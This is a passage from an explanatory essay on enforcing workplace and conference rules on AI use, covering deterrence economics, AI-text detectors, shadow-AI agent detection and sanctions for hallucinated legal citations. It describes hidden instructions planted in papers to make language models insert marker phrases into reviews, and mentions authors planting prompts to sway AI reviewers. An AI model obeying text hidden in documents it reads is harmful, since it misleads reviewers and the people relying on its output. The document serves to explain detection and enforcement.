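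The evidence against false positives was decent but limited. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing scored 50% or more. By the usual statistical standard, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, or some 19 papers in a track of this size. The test also showed only that Pangram rarely mistakes unaided human writing for AI writing. For edited writing, which the rule partly allowed, the chairs' only evidence was their ten samples.

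The chairs rejected 178 papers without review or the ordinary right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored 90% or more. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had something else against them, such as an author with another rejected paper. An author's other rejected paper is weak evidence about who wrote this one, yet authors lost their appeal because of it. The last 22 scored only 50% or more, but their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. The case against those 22 is stronger than their scores suggest, because the chairs only had to doubt the declaration, not decide how much AI help was too much.

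Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and the chairs gave their authors until June 15 to supply a version history. It had to include a draft from before they used AI and one from just after the heaviest AI edits. The authors also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked the result. The chairs thought the research community should not have to separate responsible heavy users from the rest. That is a fair reason to put the burden of proof on authors who knew they should keep their drafts, but the track's policy had not told them to. Someone who had kept overwriting a single file could not produce a history in 13 days. The chairs expect audit trails to become standard, which would at least give later authors notice. They published their account before the deadline, so it does not show how many of the 123 papers passed.

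Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia's objection to detector scores applies to the 178 rejections, since a bare number gives an accused author no claim to rebut. They also note that detectors make more errors on people writing English as a second language, and the chairs did not report error rates for that group. Their warning about rare violations has less force here, because even 19 false positives would be a small part of the 301 papers the chairs acted on. Kevin Munger (2026), a journal editor, is much less worried. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, he considers Pangram "basically always right" about ordinary AI prose, though he offers no measurements.

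### Requiring disclosure instead

For 2026, ICLR, another large machine learning conference, let authors use a language model for anything, even to produce an entire piece of research, but required them to disclose any use in both the paper and the submission form. Human authors were responsible for the work, including any falsehoods the model introduced. The two kinds of rule make different breaches provable.

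| What the author did | Ban on AI-written text | Duty to disclose any AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Had a model write most of the paper and declared it | Breach, proved by the declaration | No breach |
| Had a model write most of the paper and said nothing | Breach, if the evidence shows how much the model wrote | Breach, if the evidence shows any use |
| Had a model fix the grammar and said nothing | No breach | Breach, but almost impossible to prove |

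The last row shows the weakness of a duty to disclose everything, since many honest people will break it without anyone being able to prove it. In November 2025, as complaints about AI-written papers mounted, ICLR said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. It used detectors only to choose papers for examination by its area chairs, the researchers who oversee reviewing. The chairs acted only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. In practice, enforcement relied on the authors' responsibility for content, because anyone can check whether a reference exists.

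The successor rule, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, is narrower. It requires authors to disclose AI help with listed tasks such as formulating mathematical claims, designing experiments and interpreting results, but only recommends disclosing help with drafting or readability. The sample statement also has authors name the listed tasks for which they did not use AI. This is useful because a specific denial is easier to disprove than silence.

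A declaration still proves little about whether the author checked the work. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) instead asked 31 researchers eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Payan and colleagues caution that an expert could pass the test on someone else's paper and a real author could fail it, so a bad result should not by itself count as a breach. Asking an adviser to explain a summary she is about to send would be a quick version of the same check.

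Editors do not always act on a provable breach. Within two months, Munger received three papers to review whose AI disclosures were missing or incomplete, and the editors declined to act each time. He considers clear standards that go unenforced worse than unclear ones. He proposes rejecting papers for being badly written, which requires no proof of AI use. This works where an organization judges the finished product anyway, but it does not help a client whose data has already gone to a chatbot.

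### Excuses that wording supplies

People often break a rule they accept after telling themselves that it does not apply this time. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described these justifications in 1957, and researchers call the process neutralization. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) applied the idea to information security by asking people how likely they would be to act as a character in a story did. One such character was a manager who broke company policy by copying a customer database to a USB drive for a business trip.

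The survey covered six excuses. People may deny responsibility because they are not sure what the policy is, deny that the breach hurts anyone, condemn the rule as unreasonable, appeal to the need to get the job done, plead a tight deadline, or feel that their good work makes up for an occasional lapse. All six correlated with a greater stated intention to break the rule, most strongly for getting the job done (0.66) and least for denying responsibility (0.34). Expecting formal sanctions had a correlation of −0.28 with that intention. Like other surveys of stated intentions, this one cannot show that the excuses cause violations.

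Unclear wording most directly supports the denial of responsibility, which was the weakest of the six excuses, so better drafting will not remove the main temptation. But unclear wording makes other excuses easier too. If a rule protects "sensitive" data without defining the word, an adviser can decide that a file with the name removed is harmless.

Severe penalties don't eliminate excuses for breaking a rule. Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, gave future auditors a scenario about altering audit papers to hide a security problem, an act that could end an auditor's career. The threat of sanctions reduced their intention to do it, but some might still deny responsibility, for instance by saying that a supervisor had pressured them. A rule should therefore state whose permission counts.

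### A workplace rule, rewritten

Consider a typical weak rule: "Staff should use AI tools responsibly and must not enter sensitive information into unauthorized tools without appropriate approval." The adviser's firm could replace it with this:

> Do not type, paste or upload anything from a client's file into an AI tool that is not on the approved list, even if you have removed the client's name. You may use the listed tools for any work, and the firm logs what you enter. Before you send a client text that an AI tool drafted, name the tool in the client's file. Only the compliance officer can grant an exception, in writing and in advance. A deadline or a manager's instruction is not an exception. If the firm believes you broke this rule, it must prove it. It will show you its evidence and give you ten working days to reply, and someone outside your team will decide. An AI detector's score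 is not proof.

The new rule drops "responsibly" because nobody could show that she had acted irresponsibly. It replaces "sensitive information" with "anything from a client's file" because reviewers can check where a text came from more easily than they can agree on how sensitive it is. The words about removing the name address the excuse that no harm was done. A list replaces "unauthorized" so that she can look up a tool before using it. If the firm keeps dated copies of the list, it can prove what was on it the day she used the tool.

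The rule replaces "appropriate approval" with a written answer from one named officer, so an employee can't use the excuse that a manager said it was fine. Requiring a note in the client's file lets the firm prove an omission by comparing the file with the approved tool's log. The firm bears the burden of proof because it holds those logs, whereas the NeurIPS authors held their own drafts. The log won't record use of a chatbot on an employee's own phone.

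The new rule would probably still leave one case unclear. If an employee types what she remembers of a client's finances into a public chatbot without opening the file, two reviewers could easily disagree about whether that information came "from a client's file". The firm should decide whether the rule covers this case before publishing it.

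## Raising the chance that a breach is found

A clear rule makes a breach provable, but somebody still has to find it. The chance of detection, d in the formula d × q × e, is the product of three chances: that the act leaves a record the organization can read, that someone or something flags the record as suspicious, and that a person looks at the flag. The organization must then prove the breach and penalize it. With the shares below, a firm penalizes 3 of every 100 breaches.

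| Step | Share that gets through | Breaches left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The act leaves a record | 50% | 50 |
| Software or a colleague flags the record | 40% | 20 |
| Someone reviews the flag | 50% | 10 |
| The firm proves the breach | 60% | 6 |
| The firm penalizes the breach | 50% | 3 |

The chance of detection is 10% and the chance of a penalty is 3%. If the financial adviser knows this, she will stop pasting client files, because her threshold is a 2% chance of a penalty. A colleague for whom the same shortcut is worth $120 will continue, because his threshold is 4%.

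Because certainty is the product of these shares, doubling any one of them doubles certainty, so the firm should start with whichever improvement takes the least money and effort. Reviewing every flag instead of half would raise certainty from 3% to 6%, but it would take more of the compliance officer's time. Penalizing every proved breach would also raise it to 6% and cost almost nothing, though managers may dislike doing it. Doing both would raise it to 12% without new software. Buying software that flags 60% of recorded breaches instead of 40% would raise it only to 4.5%.

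An improvement at one step can also be lost at the next. Suppose the compliance officer receives 20 flags a week and has time to review ten. If the firm makes its software sensitive enough to flag twice as many breaches, he receives 40 flags but still reviews only ten, so certainty does not change. If many of the extra flags are mistakes, certainty falls.

The 50% in the top row is an average of very different cases. Perhaps nearly every upload from a company laptop leaves a record and almost none from an employee's own phone does. The adviser knows which device she is using, so the chance for that device matters more to her than the average. An approved tool that she prefers to her phone, and that logs what she enters, may therefore do more for this step than extra monitoring.

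### What each means of detection can see

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reviews the tools that companies already have for finding unapproved AI. The table's entries on network logs, data-loss controls and software inventories are based on that review.

| Means | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Which AI services company devices connect to, including chatbots in a browser | Which program made the connection; many laptops outside the office; models that run on the laptop itself |
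| Data-loss controls | Which sensitive data went to which AI service | Which AI programs are running on a machine |
| Software inventories | AI products that someone installed | Home-made scripts; whether anyone uses an installed product |
| Text detectors | Finished text that resembles AI writing | What the author pasted into a chatbot; whether a model wrote the text or only polished it |
| Planted markers | That a marked document went through a model | Any use whose output never comes back to the organization |
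| Random audits | Any recorded breach in the sample, including kinds nobody thought to look for | Everything outside the sample |
| AI review of logs | Suspicious entries among far more records than staff could read | Anything the logs don't contain |

A detection method has to match the act that the rule forbids. The adviser's breach is an upload through a browser, which network logs and data-loss controls are good at detecting.

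Random audits can catch some of the breaches that the software misses. In the example, the firm flags and reviews 20% of recorded breaches. If the compliance officer also examined a random tenth of the other records, he would look at 28% of recorded breaches, and certainty would rise from 3% to 4.2%. If the firm fixes the sampling rate in advance, it also avoids a problem from the inspection game, in which the officer stops checking once his checks find nothing.

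An AI model that reads logs can go through every entry and pass the suspicious ones to a person, which shortens review. However, it creates no new records, and it reads what staff wrote, which may include things about their health or their boss. Canale and Soulis, who discuss European and especially French law, note that French employers must tell employees about any device that collects personal information on them, and that companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before they introduce monitoring. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive. Monitoring that staff resent can also provoke the rule-breaking it was meant to find. But the legal duty to give notice does not weaken deterrence, because monitoring deters staff only if they know about it.

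### Finding AI agents on company machines

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files or running commands, and software carries them out on the user's computer. Agents are harder to find than chatbots. Some are commercial products, but others are scripts of a few dozen lines that an employee wrote, with no installer or product name. The employee may not know that a policy exists.

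Detectors can't reliably identify agents by looking for programs that stay connected to a remote service while running commands, because ordinary software does this too. For example, package installers and many administrators' scripts download files and run commands. Canale and Soulis describe "behavioural twins", two programs that behave identically although one connects to an AI model and the other to, say, a catalog of software packages. A detector that relies only on behavior must either flag both or miss both.

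Canale and Soulis therefore built a free detector for Windows that also checks which service a program connects to. It compares connections with a catalog of 184 entries for AI services and looks for programs that both contact one of these services and run commands. It also searches the machine's installed software, settings and history for 39 known AI tools. To test it, they wrote 12 artificial agents and ran them alongside nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioral twins. They repeated the test five times and counted a program as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

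| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior of common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

The list of names found none of the 12 agents because all were home-made, though it did find the commercial tools on the test laptop. The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, and two of the 12 agents were found in only three runs out of five. All the tests ran on one laptop, and with so few agents, the true share found could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

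The timing of the tests also favored the detector, because each scan began seconds after an agent started, whereas a company would scan about once an hour. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector can identify them only while the computer still has a record of the name it looked up. In a separate test, that record lasted five minutes at most. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps a single connection open to such a provider. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the catalog.

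Repeated scans can make up for the low detection rate of a single scan when a provider has its own addresses. Canale and Soulis ran an agent that connected intermittently to such a provider, scanned for it at 40 random moments, and detected it 15 times. If each hourly scan has that 37.5% chance and the scans are independent, five scans during use will detect the agent about 90% of the time. A firm that scans hourly is therefore likely to detect repeated use, even though it will miss most single uses.

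When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it displays a notice that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy, but it doesn't block the agent. The employee must tick a box to close the notice, which returns at every scan until the agent is gone. Microsoft's comparable product scans for agents on a set list, and according to its deployment guidance, "end users are not notified or affected". Silent discovery gives the security team a list of agents but doesn't raise employees' perceived certainty of being caught. Canale and Soulis tested the detector but not how employees respond to the notice, and they worry that people will tire of it. Their worry seems justified, because the office workers' browsing soon crept back up after a pop-up warning.

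### When flags are wrong

In the example of the conference with 20,000 papers, most of the flagged authors were innocent once violations became rare. A detector's false positive rate also determines how much time is spent reviewing false flags. Suppose a firm checks 10,000 documents, of which 2%, or 200, break its rule. A detector that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other documents produces 180 true flags and 98 false ones. If each flag takes half an hour to review, the compliance officer spends 49 hours reviewing documents from people who did nothing wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves the 180 true flags and only about 10 false ones.

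Successful deterrence makes breaches rarer, so a larger share of the detector's flags are false. If breaches fell to 0.2% of 10,000 documents, the same detector, which wrongly flags 1% of innocent documents, would find 18 of the 20 breaches and still flag about 100 innocent documents.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. In that case, another detector with the same error rates would cut the 98 false flags to about one and keep 162 of the 180 true ones. But two text detectors probably make similar mistakes, for instance on formal prose, so a different kind of evidence is better, such as a log entry or an invented reference.

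Penalties based on false flags also weaken deterrence directly. The condition b > p × s assumes that people who keep the rule are safe. If they face a chance p₀ of a mistaken penalty, and people who break the rule face a chance p₁, a person breaks it when

b > (p₁ − p₀) × s

A detector that flags 90% of AI-written texts and 1% of human ones barely narrows the gap between p₁ and p₀. But suppose a rule lets people use AI to polish their own writing, and the detector flags half of the polished texts. If the organization penalized every flag, it would punish honest users for half of the texts they polished as the rule allows. For them, p₀ would be 50% and p₁ would be 90%, so breaking the rule would raise their chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points, less than half of what the 90% detection rate suggests.

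### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) avoided this problem by planting evidence instead of judging style. Researchers review one another's papers for the conference, and by late 2025 many were using chatbots to do it. In December, the program chairs announced two policies (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Policy A banned reviewers from using language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish the review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

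The chairs had surveyed earlier reviewers and found that about 40% strongly preferred a ban (Policy A) and 30% strongly preferred permission (Policy B). They therefore let reviewers state a preference, and authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. Reviewers worked under Policy A only if they had asked for it or said that either policy was fine. The chairs also conceded that they could not realistically enforce parts of Policy B.

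For Policy A, the organizers used a method that Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, had developed with Nihar Shah, who became the conference's scientific integrity chair. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They then added hidden text to the paper's PDF that instructed any language model to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

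*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reported that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The conference requires one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing to meet that requirement. The chairs rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted every offending review and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

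The chairs put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. With roughly 53,000 such reviews, a text detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews could have flagged more than 500 of them. The planted phrases produce fewer false positives because their error rate depends on the organizers' random draw, not on how people write. A reviewer with an unusual style, or one writing in a second language, is no more likely than anyone else to accidentally use two phrases picked at random for that paper. The 0.0001 figure covers only accidental matches, so the human check was still necessary.

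Agarwal and colleagues admitted that the method was easy to get around, and a description of it was public for almost the whole review period, yet it still caught 506 reviewers. A typical one had probably saved a few hours and lost a paper that took months to write. Because the method worked so well on anyone who copied a model's output, taking that risk made sense only for someone who thought a penalty very unlikely or never considered it. The conference had displayed the no-AI rule in its reviewing system, with a reminder on each paper, but reviewers may not have known about the detection method. The chairs' December announcement had said only that they planned to use automated tools.

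The case doesn't prove that publicity fails to deter, because the 506 include only reviewers who were unaware of the trap or careless. Others may have heard about it and stopped using AI or stopped copying its output.

It is also a poor measure of how many reviewers used AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously in July, excluding those already caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The hidden phrases flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS had used on position papers. It classified only 52% of the reviews of Policy A papers as human-written.

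These figures differ so widely partly because they count different acts. The phrases appear only when a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and then copies its output. A reviewer who writes an assessment and asks a chatbot to fix the English breaks Policy A without triggering the phrases, though Pangram may well classify the result as AI text. The survey covered all of these uses, but only a minority replied, and the conference's best-rated reviewers were overrepresented among them.

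The ban did have some effect. The conference randomly assigned one of the two policies to reviewers who had accepted either, and Kim and colleagues compared the two groups. Pangram classified 48% of the reviews as human-written under the ban, against 35% under the permissive policy. But this compares two rules, so it can't show how much of the difference came from fear of being caught and how much from reviewers keeping their agreement.

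### The same trap at NeurIPS 2026

Shah passed his method on to NeurIPS, which used it in its main program a few months later. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) forbade reviewers to share submissions with anyone, including "any unsanctioned LLMs". Its hidden instructions asked for phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many reviewers it caught.

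ICML's error figure may not apply to NeurIPS. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that she found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used a few stock phrases instead of a new random pair for each paper, an honest reviewer could more easily write one by chance, especially if the phrases were as ordinary as that one. The organizers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

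The trap also harmed one paper's authors, who had nothing to do with reviewers' use of AI. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word files, which makes some of the hidden text visible. He recommended rejecting the paper because he assumed its authors had planted the instruction to win a favorable review, as some authors have done. He withdrew the recommendation after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. The organizers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalize the authors, but a reviewer who didn't ask may never have learned this. A false positive rate for reviews doesn't count this kind of error.

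Auer's main objection was that a trap which "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Reviewers are unpaid, and a conference can't make them read carefully. Shah replied that the approach was feasible and that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review, because people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI output without any effort. He has a point, since authors rely on reviewers' good faith too, and a reviewer who hands a paper to a chatbot has already failed its author. But the support he described came after ICML, where reviewers under the ban had chosen it or accepted it in advance, whereas NeurIPS gave its reviewers no choice between policies.

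Auer's objection applies less to planted markers than to keeping their use secret. An organization could announce that it marks documents, and what happens to people it catches, without revealing the markers themselves. It would catch fewer people, since some would be more careful, but staff and reviewers would know the consequences and think they were more likely to be caught. Keeping the practice secret makes sense if the aim is to remove bad reviewers from one year's pool, but not if the aim is deterrence.

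In a separate experiment, NeurIPS also tested a permitted way for reviewers to use AI. It randomly assigned reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI or with one of two versions of a language model built into the reviewing system. Several reviewers in the ICML survey had asked for a vetted tool of this kind that logs its use. Such a tool would give organizers a record of what reviewers did in it, but Kim and colleagues point out that providing one does not ensure that reviewers use only that tool.

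## Setting the size and speed of the penalty

A firm that knows roughly how often it penalizes a breach can work out how large the penalty has to be. Since people break a rule when b > p × s, the penalty has to be larger than

s = b / p

Pasting a client's file into an unapproved chatbot saves a financial adviser work worth $60. If she thinks the chance of a penalty is 1%, only a penalty that costs her more than $6,000 will stop her. If she thinks it is 20%, a penalty of more than $300 is enough. If mistakes also give her a 0.5% chance of a penalty when she follows the rule, then a 1% chance for breaking it is only half a percentage point higher, and the firm needs a penalty of more than $12,000.

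The firm doesn't have to supply the whole amount. Suppose any penalty would also lose her some of her colleagues' respect, a loss she values at $250. At a 20% chance of detection, the firm needs to add only $50, and a tedious hour with the compliance officer would be enough. At 1%, it still needs to add $5,750.

Few employers have a suitable penalty of that size for a shortcut that saves an hour. French labor law forbids employers to fine their staff. A firm that dismisses someone instead may have to convince a court that the breach was serious enough, which the Beijing insurer failed to do. It is also hard to convince staff that the penalty is fair when, out of every 100 advisers who paste a file, 99 keep their $60 and one loses $6,000 for doing the same thing.

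Becker's strategy of catching few people and punishing them severely has limits even in theory. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is generally less than the richest people own, and may be less than most people own. Salaries also differ within a firm, so a $6,000 fine might be two weeks' pay for a partner and two months' pay for an assistant.

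A more common obstacle is that managers are reluctant to impose a harsh penalty. In the earlier example, a firm proved 6 of every 100 breaches and penalized half of those. With a penalty worth $2,000, the expected cost of a breach is 3% of $2,000, or $60. If the firm triples the penalty to $6,000, and its managers impose it in only a tenth of the proved cases because they don't want to lose a good adviser over one file, the expected cost falls to 0.6% of $6,000, or $36, so the harsher penalty deters less.

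### Why harsher penalties need more proof

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, turned this into a general objection. In earlier models, policymakers could choose the probability and size of a fine separately. Andreoni argued that where guilt must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt, conviction becomes less likely as the penalty rises. Punishing every offense as harshly as possible may therefore encourage crime, and fines should rise with the seriousness of the offense.

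The logic is easy to see with a manager who is unsure whether an employee broke a rule. Let w be how bad he thinks it is to punish an innocent person, and g how bad he thinks it is to let a real breach go. He should punish when his confidence in the employee's guilt is greater than

w / (w + g)

If a manager thinks a mistaken warning is about as bad as a missed breach, he will issue the warning once he is more than 50% sure that the employee broke the rule. If he thinks a mistaken dismissal is 19 times as bad as a missed breach, he needs to be 95% sure before dismissing anyone. Suppose he passes 50% in 60 of every 100 cases but reaches 95% in only 15. Dismissal then has to hurt the employee four times as much as a warning to deter equally well.

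Better evidence weakens the effect, since strong proof convinces both cautious and bold managers. For example, ICML's planted phrases gave the chairs strong enough proof to reject 497 submissions. A firm whose only evidence is a text detector's score should keep its penalties mild.

### Keeping something in reserve

Severe penalties for small breaches can also encourage larger ones. The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Penalties should leave people a reason to choose the smaller offense over the larger one, a principle he called *marginal deterrence*.

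A hypothetical analyst can save work worth $250 by uploading one client's file to a public chatbot, or work worth $350 by uploading the whole client database. The penalty for either breach is dismissal, which would cost him $20,000, and he puts the chance of being dismissed at 1%. The expected cost is $200 either way, so he expects to gain $50 from uploading the file and $150 from uploading the database. He therefore uploads the database. If the firm cuts the penalty for a single file to $5,000, his expected gain from uploading the file rises to $200, so he uploads only the file.

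The smaller penalty, however, no longer deters the adviser. Her shortcut is worth only $60, so she would not have risked dismissal at an expected cost of $200, but she will risk an expected cost of $50. The firm can solve both problems by raising the certainty of punishment from 1% to 2%. Uploading a single file then has an expected cost of $100, which deters the adviser. Uploading the database has an expected cost of $400, so the analyst still uploads one file but has no reason to upload the database instead.

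A graduated scale of penalties also helps deter further breaches after the first. An employee who would certainly be dismissed if a first breach were discovered faces no greater penalty for repeating it every day.

### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also be too small, and a small penalty may work less well than none. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four, and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for any delay of ten minutes or more, added to a monthly bill of about $380 per child. They dropped the fine at the start of the 17th week. The table gives the average number of late pickups per center per week.

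| Centers | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centers | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the first week of the fine, late pickups fell to 6.5 per center. They then rose for about three weeks and stayed high even after the fine ended.

Parents were sure the teachers would notice a late pickup, so the chance of detection cannot explain the result. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, and that parents who worried the center might eventually do something serious were rarely late. Parents learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and removing the fine did not bring the worry back. The fine was also close to what a babysitter would have charged, since babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents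 rarely came more than half an hour late.

Living Economics, a teaching website, points to how the centers collected the fine. Hardly anyone knew who had been late, the fine was added to the regular monthly bill, and it did not rise with repeated delays. All of this is normal for a service that parents buy.

Some people doubted the experiment, and the economist Ariel Rubinstein pressed for a second study with more safeguards. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated it in ten centers over 18 weeks, this time recording each family's delays and getting the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Late pickups again rose under the fine and did not fall when it ended. Families who had often been late before the fine increased their delays the most. In online surveys about the same situation, however, respondents have said that a fine would make them *less*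 likely to be late, and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. These stated intentions are a reason not to expect the effect from every fine, though they don't refute two field experiments. Gneezy and Rustichini didn't claim that every fine has this effect, and thought a very large one would have stopped the delays.

The conditions in Haifa suggest that employees will treat a workplace penalty as a price when they know the amount in advance, it never changes, nobody asks for an explanation, and paying closes the matter. A firm that charged a team's budget $50 for each unapproved upload would meet all four conditions. A team leader who used to worry about what the compliance officer might do would now weigh the $50 against meeting her deadline. A written warning may cost an employee no more than $50 in the short run, but it doesn't close the matter, because the next breach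 will bring a heavier penalty.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

For three years, courts have publicly penalized people who file court decisions without checking whether a chatbot invented them. These plausible inventions are known as hallucinations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions, according to Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The case was reported around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison expected it to warn other professionals off the same mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, later called that assumption naive.

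Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The yearly US figures below are counts from his database, made by Langham (2026) in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* and by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Year | US cases, all parties | US cases involving a lawyer |
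|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by late July | 361 by mid-October |

By late November 2026, the worldwide total of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings was 2,334. New cases had begun to slow, from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. They have not slowed in every country. The barrister Matthew Lee had listed 76 confirmed or suspected British cases by early September (Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*), and Lee's tracker reached 100 eight weeks later.

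Meanwhile the largest penalties grew about twentyfold. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Judge Mark Clarke dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, and two lawyers have to pay a total of $110,204, made up of a $15,500 fine and $94,704 of the other side's legal fees (Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*). As of October 2026, that total was the largest in the database's US cases. In Canada, a tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, the country's highest figure for such a case (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)).

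Clarke used a tariff that Oregon's Court of Appeals had just set, of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. He worried that lawyers would treat it as a price. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer might decide that handing the research to a chatbot was worth $500 a case. So he added the fees, which nobody can calculate in advance. Three months later the Court of Appeals applied its tariff to another brief and calculated a minimum of $16,500, but cut it to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained himself fully and changed his office's procedures. Judges, like managers, reduce penalties that seem too harsh for the person in front of them.

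The typical penalty has not grown. Among US cases involving lawyers and a sum of money, the median is $3,000, less than in *Mata*. Most cases bring no financial penalty. Langham counted money sanctions in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Some of the newer cases may still end in a fine, and about 60% of the cases in both years involved people without a lawyer, whom courts may treat more gently. Even so, lawyers have little reason to think being caught has become more expensive.

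Penalties also come slowly. The first fake citations in *Couvrette* reached the court in January 2025. The court imposed the fine that December and awarded fees the following March. In June 2026 the lead lawyer had still not paid the fine.

Carelessness explains part of the rise in cases. A lawyer who believes the chatbot's cases are real doesn't weigh the penalty for citing fake ones, but he does choose whether to look them up, and a low chance of being penalized makes it easier to choose wrongly. About 27% of the US lawyer cases in the database involved a payment, and the median was $3,000. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case and someone notices half of these, the expected cost of not checking is about $20. An hour of a lawyer's time costs far more. The money alone therefore gives him hardly any reason to check, though a prudent lawyer still would, because the $20 leaves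 out the embarrassment, the damage to the client's case and the professional discipline that followed in about a fifth of the cases.

Perceived certainty may be lower still, because few lawyers know anyone this has happened to. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 US court cases since 2023. Clio sells software to law firms, and its figure includes many cases in which nobody used AI and misses fakes that nobody caught, but it gives a fair idea of how remote the danger looks to an ordinary lawyer. Judges also have little time to look for fakes. One in Texas wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for it (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

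Wider use of AI would raise the count even if each user became more careful. If ten times as many people use chatbots for legal research and each is half as likely to file a fake, cases rise fivefold. Many of the new users have no law license to lose. Better detection also raises the count, since Charlotin started collecting cases only in April 2025 and probably missed some earlier ones. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis now attach warnings to decisions that mention invented citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which makes such decisions easier to find.

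Nobody has measured how many filings use AI, so the counts can't separate these explanations. Wider use and better counting probably account for most of the jump from 37 cases to 524, since neither carelessness nor low certainty was new in 2025. Low certainty better explains why the heavy penalties did so little to slow the rise. The fall during 2026 is also poor evidence for deterrence, because Charlotin credits it mainly to better AI models. Part of the fall may come from errors becoming harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a shift from invented cases to false quotations and misstatements of law, which a reader can't catch just by looking up the case name.

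### A graduated schedule for an AI use policy

The adviser's firm could use the schedule below. "Protected data" means client information that a law or contract protects, such as account numbers or health records.

| Breach | Penalty | How fast the firm acts | How long it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
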